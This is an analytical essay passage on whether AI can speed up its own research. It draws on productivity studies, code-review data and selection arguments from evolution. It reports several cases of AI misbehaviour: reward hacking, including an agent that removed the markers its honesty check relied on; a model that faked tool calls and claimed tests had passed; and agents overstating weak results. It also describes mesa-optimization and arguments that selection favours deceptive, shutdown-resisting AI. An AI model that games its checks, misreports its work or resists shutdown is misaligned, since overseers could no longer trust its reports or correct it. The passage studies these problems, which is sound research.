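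The value of $a$ is uncertain. If a company spends its research money as efficiently as possible, each input's exponent equals its share of the spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If AI replaced all the researchers and everything else stayed fixed, $a$ would be about 1/3, and acceleration would require $\lambda/\beta$ to exceed 3. This threshold may be too high, since better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments of a given size. But if experiments must grow as models do, much of that benefit disappears. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing power, but it was inconclusive.

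The exponent can also change. Suppose training requires two processes, and AI improves only one. As that process needs fewer resources, the other accounts for nearly all the resources used, as in Amdahl's law. Progress may then come in "growth spurts", as the economists call them. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with tasks whose results take many, such as designing a new type of model.

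### How strong the feedback is now

Unlike the argument from human evolution, this model depends on quantities that AI companies could measure. When ability grows at a steady rate, $R^\lambda$ must grow as fast as $A^\beta$, so

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{g_A}{g_R},$$

where $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both as tripling every year, which gives a ratio of 1.

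The remaining question is how much research effort rises when AI improves. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures AI ability by combining many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency is estimated to add about 7 ECI points. For progress to accelerate without growth in other inputs, each point must raise research effort by at least 15%, so that effort grows roughly in step with efficiency.

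They then compare this with what engineers report. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, AI had no clearly positive effect on engineers' productivity. In a later Anthropic survey, staff estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. At 15% per point, engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

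The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table applies the same formula to several of these estimates, assuming research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | $\lambda/\beta$ | Needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
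| 2.5 times | Initial training, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, the reported 9% would already be enough, so the conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining depends on an uncertain number. But 9% is probably too high, because it is based on a gain in tasks that people do, while research effort also includes experiments. The survey also relied on the staff's own estimates, which were for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

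Anthropic reports that the survey covered 130 employees on its research teams, and it expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities, cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. A doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point, below every threshold in the table.

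The 9% is also an average, and the most recent points may have raised productivity by more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak to sustain acceleration now, but that it is getting stronger and could soon be strong enough. METR adds that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of the work.

### What happened when code became cheap

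Software companies are an example of generation speeding up before testing does. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests its engineers merged. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it. The company put no limit on its engineers' use of commercial AI coding tools.

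The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes in output over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. The company approached its target only in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

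The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers didn't reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The gain was concentrated in newer code, with very little in older code. The developers also chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers regard the company as an unusually favourable case.

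Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. The company thus avoided the limit described by Amdahl's law partly by having people check each change less.

The share of changes that developers later undid stayed about the same, and so did fixes after merging. Because engineers merged about twice as many changes, the total number undone rose. Some of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, or automated review may have replaced it well. Faults may also appear later or have gone unnoticed. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right, and a count of merged changes doesn't show whether customers received twice as much useful software.

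Open-source AI projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) checked whether pull requests in repositories from 224 organisations had a formal review by someone other than their author. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without these traces, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with them. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for most of it. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

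Code written by AI may take people longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. This increase is small compared with the effect of submitting more code. If a developer submits twice as many changes and each needs 11.8% more rounds, the total number of rounds rises by a factor of about 2.2, mostly because there are more changes.

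### Research without an automatic score

It is harder to judge whether a study has answered a research question than to test whether software runs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

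The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and clearly rejected both. The agents had proposed directions close to the authors' own, but they tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.

The cost of testing did not hold these agents back. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Automated reviewers also gave them useful criticism, never accepting their drafts and raising many of the problems that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better study, and cheap testing helps little if an agent can't use the results.

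Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different surrounding software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But they tested only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Each paper needs days of careful reading by an expert on its exact question, which makes it hard to test more and limits how well researchers can measure whether AI can do research.

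Ordinary peer review is faster but less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and half of the variation in scores was subjective. If we treat that half as noise, the scores correlate with a paper's quality at about 0.71. Choosing the best-scoring paper would then achieve only about 71% of the gain possible with a perfect evaluator, however many papers an AI could write.

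### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic based the measure on internal records such as Slack messages, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas it measured.

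Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026), calls these figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figures show a rapid change in who does the work, but they don't measure how much faster it gets done. If the 26% of the work that Claude led had once taken 26% of the time and now took none, then by Amdahl's law the work as a whole would be only about 1.35 times faster. The real effect could be larger if Claude also speeds up the work it does jointly with people, or smaller if the slowest steps are in other parts of the work.

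### Signs that the limit is loosening

Amdahl's law sets a lasting limit only if testing never gets faster. The search that took 20 hours of testing and 80 of generation becomes about 4.6 times faster when only generation speeds up, by a factor of 50. If testing also becomes five times faster, the total falls to 5.6 hours, making the search about 18 times faster than at the start.

Anthropic has automated part of its testing. Claude now reads every proposed change to the company's code before it is merged. Anthropic tried this check on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. The check helps human reviewers, but it would have missed the rest of those bugs.

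AI has improved fastest where the test is already automatic. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These numbers depend on how much the original code could be improved, and Anthropic warns against reading them as gains in real training.

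A good automatic score can also make more open-ended research possible. Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. On the scoring scale, 0% was the weaker model's performance and 100% was the stronger model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such score to improve, which may explain part of the difference.

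Better judgement about what to try next would reduce the number of tests needed. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive direction, and had various Claude models suggest what to do instead. Another Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

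Those cases favoured the AI, because Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was good, the judge preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The trend is evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers'. A Claude model did the judging, so the result partly depends on how well Claude can recognise good research.

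The supply of experiments is growing too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. They also quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for AI coding within the company grew a hundredfold in six months. If better AI earns more money and companies spend it on chips, the number of experiments will grow with AI's ability instead of staying fixed as in the simple model. That feedback is slower, because companies have to build and power data centres. Local opposition can also block construction, and at least 20 American data centre projects fell through after protests in the first three months of 2026.

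## What selection favours and where it leads

The resources needed for testing affect how fast a system improves, and the test itself affects what the system becomes. Some writers argue from evolution that selection tends to produce intelligence. Others argue that selection can produce a system whose goals differ from what selection rewarded. A test may also be a poor measure of what people want, whether or not the system has goals.

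### Whether evolution tends towards intelligence

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought human intelligence was an accident. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined replaying the history of life from the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil deposit about 500 million years old. He argued that nobody looking at the animals of that time could have predicted which would leave descendants. One of them was *Pikaia*, a small swimmer that he took to be an early relative of the vertebrates. If its lineage had died out, animals like humans might never have evolved. Gould called this dependence on particular events contingency.

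Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, came to the opposite view. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he argued that only a few designs work well, so separate lineages keep arriving at the same ones, which biologists call convergence. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, independently evolved eyes that focus light through a lens. On this view, if *Pikaia* had died out, other animals would have become intelligent instead.

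All twelve of Lenski's populations of bacteria became fitter in much the same way, but only one evolved the ability to eat citrate. Intelligence could be a common result of evolution, like the gains in fitness, or a rare one, like the ability to eat citrate.

New Caledonian crows make hooks from twigs and use them to pull grubs out of wood, although their last common ancestor with apes lived about 300 million years ago. But as far as anyone knows, only one lineage has reached the human level. Suppose five lineages became as clever as crows or apes, and each then had a 50% chance of reaching the human level by now. Among planets where at least one lineage succeeded, only 16% would have exactly one success. If each lineage had a 10% chance, 80% would. The single success on Earth is therefore evidence for the lower chance by a factor of about five, or less if the first species to succeed tends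 to hold back the others.

Intelligence might be rare partly because brains use a lot of energy. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues reported breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains. After two generations, brain size differed by about 9% between the two groups. The large-brained females did better at a task that involved telling numbers apart, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. An animal that gains little from extra thinking may do better with a small brain. A young sea squirt, for instance, has a simple brain while it swims, and absorbs most of it after attaching itself to a rock.

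The most complex organisms have nevertheless become more complex since the first cells. In *Full House* (1996), Gould argued that this could happen without selection favouring complexity, because life began near the lowest possible complexity and could only spread upwards. Suppose many lineages start at the minimum and each moves up or down one step at random, staying in place when a step would take it below the minimum. On average, they will be about 7.5 steps above the minimum after 100 moves and about 79 after 10,000. The minimum will still be the most common level, much as bacteria are still far more numerous than animals.

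Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe this view as growing but controversial. They add that strong selection can even limit complexity by removing every departure from a design that already works well. Biologists can test the view by looking at lineages whose complexity is far above the minimum. If nothing pushes complexity upwards, it should fall about as often as it rises in these lineages.

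AI developers deliberately select for ability, so AI can become more intelligent whether Gould or Conway Morris was right. Their dispute matters more for whether a search would find intelligence without anyone aiming it there.

### What selection rewards and what a system pursues

Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but few people try to leave as many as possible. People use contraception, and most men who could father dozens of children through a sperm bank never try. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use this example to explain how a trained AI system might pursue a goal its developers did not choose.

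They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't searching for anything. A neural network that classifies images probably isn't either. A network that compares possible plans would be an optimizer, and its own objective could differ from the score used in training. Write $O_{\text{base}}$ for the training score and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ for the system's own objective. Training then looks for the weights

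$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta \mathrm{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi \mathrm{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the behaviour that a system with weights $\theta$ chooses. The training score depends on this behaviour, not on the objective behind it. Two systems that behave alike therefore score alike, whatever they are pursuing.

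Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and the training score can't show which. The difference appears only when the agent enters a maze with a blue door and a red object. If 1% of the training mazes were like this, an agent that looks for red would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 mazes without a mistake, but a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000.

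In 2022 Lauro Langosco and his colleagues observed this kind of failure in an agent they had trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain why a substitute goal can be useful. Early humans could not observe their genes, so a person who cared only about spreading them would have had to work out why food and friends mattered. A child would have had to realise that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the child's chance of reproducing twenty years later. Hunger, affection and pain make this reasoning unnecessary, and in the past they were good enough guides to reproduction. Training might favour substitute goals in AI systems for the same reason.

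Evolution is a poor model of training in one important way, because it shapes behaviour much less directly than training does. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* quotes and disputes a passage by Pope, according to which selection only slightly changes the balance of traits in a species each generation. Selection also has to work through genes. The human genome contains about six billion bits, while the brain has about $10^{14}$ connections. That is less than one bit for every 10,000 connections, so genes can set only general rules for how a brain grows and learns.

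In training, by contrast, an example can reward one particular answer, and the algorithm adjusts each weight according to its effect on the score. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary deep learning has no bottleneck like DNA, and call the comparison with evolution only an "evocative analogy". A language model has also read a lot about what people want, whereas early humans knew nothing about genes. If developers find that a model behaves badly in a new situation, they can train it on examples of that situation, but evolution could not prepare people for modern contraception before it existed.

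These differences make a mismatch like the human one less likely, but even very direct training scores only a system's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with a reward whenever the lamp is on. A system that values light and one that values pressing the button will both press it as often as they can. The ten-second delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but training does not favour either system, because both behave the same way.

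A person's upbringing may be a closer comparison to AI training than evolution is. Parents can give immediate and specific feedback, but praising a child for telling the truth may still teach her only to avoid getting caught, rather than to value honesty. Contraception shows that a mismatch between reward and goal is possible, but not how often training will produce one. Experiments like the one with the coin are better evidence, because researchers can change the training and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

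### Scores that programs can exploit

A program with no goals of its own can still go wrong if its score measures the wrong thing. Oved and colleagues, who compared search strategies over many runs, found an example in a task about scheduling transactions. A program receives three sets of 100 transactions and has to order each set so that the work finishes quickly. If the total time is $T$, the score is

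$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1+T}.$$

The evaluator checks that the transactions in a schedule form a valid order, but not that the schedule includes every transaction. The table shows the best program from forty runs of each strategy.

| Strategy | Score | Total time | Transactions scheduled, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 |

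AdaEvolve's program scored about four times as high as any earlier result because it scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each set. OpenEvolve's program scheduled all the transactions in two sets but left out about 45 from the third. EvoX's program, which scored lowest, was the only one that scheduled every transaction.

Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs produced the one-transaction trick, so a study that ran it once would have had a 5% chance of seeing the trick, and one that ran it three times about a 15% chance. The trick also distorted AdaEvolve's mean score per run, which was 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both runs with the trick scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last instead of first.

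More searching makes such exploits more likely to win. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits the evaluator and scores higher than any legitimate candidate can. The top scorer among 100 candidates will then be an exploit about 10% of the time, and among 10,000 it almost always will be. More runs also give people more chances to notice the fault, but only if somebody reads the winning program. In this case, checking that every transaction appears in the schedule would fix the fault.

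A similar problem arose when Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce false reports of tool use. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed, but it had run none of them.

To detect these reports, the researchers had the software add special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one. Each agent received a score from 0 to 2 on each of three tasks. It could score above 1 on a task only if the check found no false reports, and the rest of the score depended on whether it had actually used tools.

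In 150 rounds, the best honest agent averaged 1.67. Earlier agents in its lineage had tried several approaches, such as deleting tool results from the text when no tool had run. Another agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage, without solving the problem. The second edit had removed the markers that the check looked for from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone.

The comments in the edited code describe the change as a move to a more structured format, so it may not have been an attempt to cheat. A search that selects by score will favour the edit either way. The agents could not see the checking functions while they edited themselves, and Zhang and colleagues found that exploits were more common when they could see them.

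### Scores that lead into dead ends

A score that correctly identifies success can still be a bad guide to the next step. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull. You have to push your fingers further in before you can get them out, so a score that rewarded only outward movement would keep you stuck.

They tested the idea with simulated robots in mazes. Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and a small neural network steered it. The usual method selected the networks whose robots finished closest to the goal. In the hard maze, however, the right path first led away from the goal and some dead ends were close to it, so robots that got stuck in those dead ends scored well.

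Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards a robot for finishing where others have not. If $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar results among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones, the novelty of result $x$ is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(x,\mu_i),$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two results are. A dead end scores well at first and then loses its value as more robots finish there. Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that selected networks at random.

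| Maze | Selected for closeness to the goal | Selected for novelty | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. In the medium maze, it always succeeded but needed about 56,000 trials on average, compared with about 18,000 for novelty search.

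Novelty search depended on the maze's outer walls. A robot in the closed maze could reach new places only by learning to steer around obstacles, but with two outer walls missing it could keep finding new places in the empty space outside without learning anything about the maze. The results also depended on which differences the researchers counted as new. When they recorded only which of 16 large squares a robot finished in, novelty search took about 117,000 trials to solve the hard maze instead of 35,000.

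These experiments also relate to Gould's account of complexity. Lehman and Stanley reason that the number of simple behaviours is limited, so a search that keeps looking for new ones must eventually find complex ones. But a complex behaviour need not be useful, and somebody still has to recognise when a robot has reached the goal. Keeping an archive of weaker candidates, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, is a compromise between following the score and ignoring it.

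### Competition among AI developers

Researchers chose the score in all these experiments. In a market, the choices of many customers and companies together decide which AI systems spread, and nobody has to intend the result. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this process is likely to favour selfish systems. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems differ from one another, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. They therefore meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
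2. Competition may weaken safety measures and make natural selection a dominant force in AI development.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the conditions that favour altruism in animals are unlikely to make AI systems altruistic towards people.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

Hendrycks compares an AI agent that must never break the law with one that only has to avoid getting caught. The less restricted agent has more options and should generally earn more for its company, so other companies will copy it. Suppose such agents start with 1% of the market and spread 5% faster per month than the others. By the replicator equation, they will have half the market after about 94 months. But if fines and lost customers reduce their monthly growth factor by 6%, their share will shrink, because $1.05\times0.94$ is slightly less than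 1. The outcome depends on what the market and the law reward, as well as on what the agents can do.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an AI system's information spread, often at the expense of others, even without selfish intent. An AI that replaces a worker would often count. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also includes AIs that help people develop more intelligent systems if those systems happen to be harder to understand. Such behaviour can easily arise in a competitive market. Hendrycks also expects systems that deceive people, seek power and resist shutdown, which is a further step.

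### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that Lewontin's conditions aren't enough to predict whether selection will favour selfishness, because dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression. They argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and then predicts the results of a narrower kind, in which nobody chooses the survivors.

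Biologists usually call an animal population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems so far to be domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. Godfrey-Smith's work on how processes can be more or less Darwinian supports their view. AI developers make large changes with some idea of what will happen. They also borrow freely from competitors, so AI systems don't form separate lineages as most animals do.

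Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. But competition does not have to favour dangerous technology. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and nuclear power became safer under strict regulation.

The comparison with airlines is only partly reassuring. A crash is easy to notice and harms the airline's own customers, who can switch to another company. An AI system may harm people who never bought it, or its faults may stay hidden until many companies depend on it. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are hard to understand, but they deny that this makes selection blind. Breeders also selected plants for centuries without understanding genes, although some of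 their potatoes were poisonous.

The potatoes suggest a weakness in the argument, because breeders can select only for what they can detect. Hendrycks points out that a product can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. Boudry and Friederich respond that an AI which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain how the selfishness arose. But the agent that removed the markers didn't need a selfish motive to get a perfect score. Selection by people can therefore favour systems that look better behaved than they are. This is still far from selection for dominance, because dominance would have to increase over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

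Domestication is also a matter of degree. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's AI research under human supervision, so an AI does part of the breeder's work. Boudry and Friederich would call AI systems feral if they began to copy themselves without human control. If the copies varied and competed for computing power and money, natural selection could favour the traits Hendrycks describes. Boudry and Friederich agree that this would be very dangerous.

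However, they doubt that highly intelligent systems would leave their own development to blind selection. Such systems could plan which changes to make and which versions to keep, as human breeders do. The direction of development would then depend on the systems' goals.
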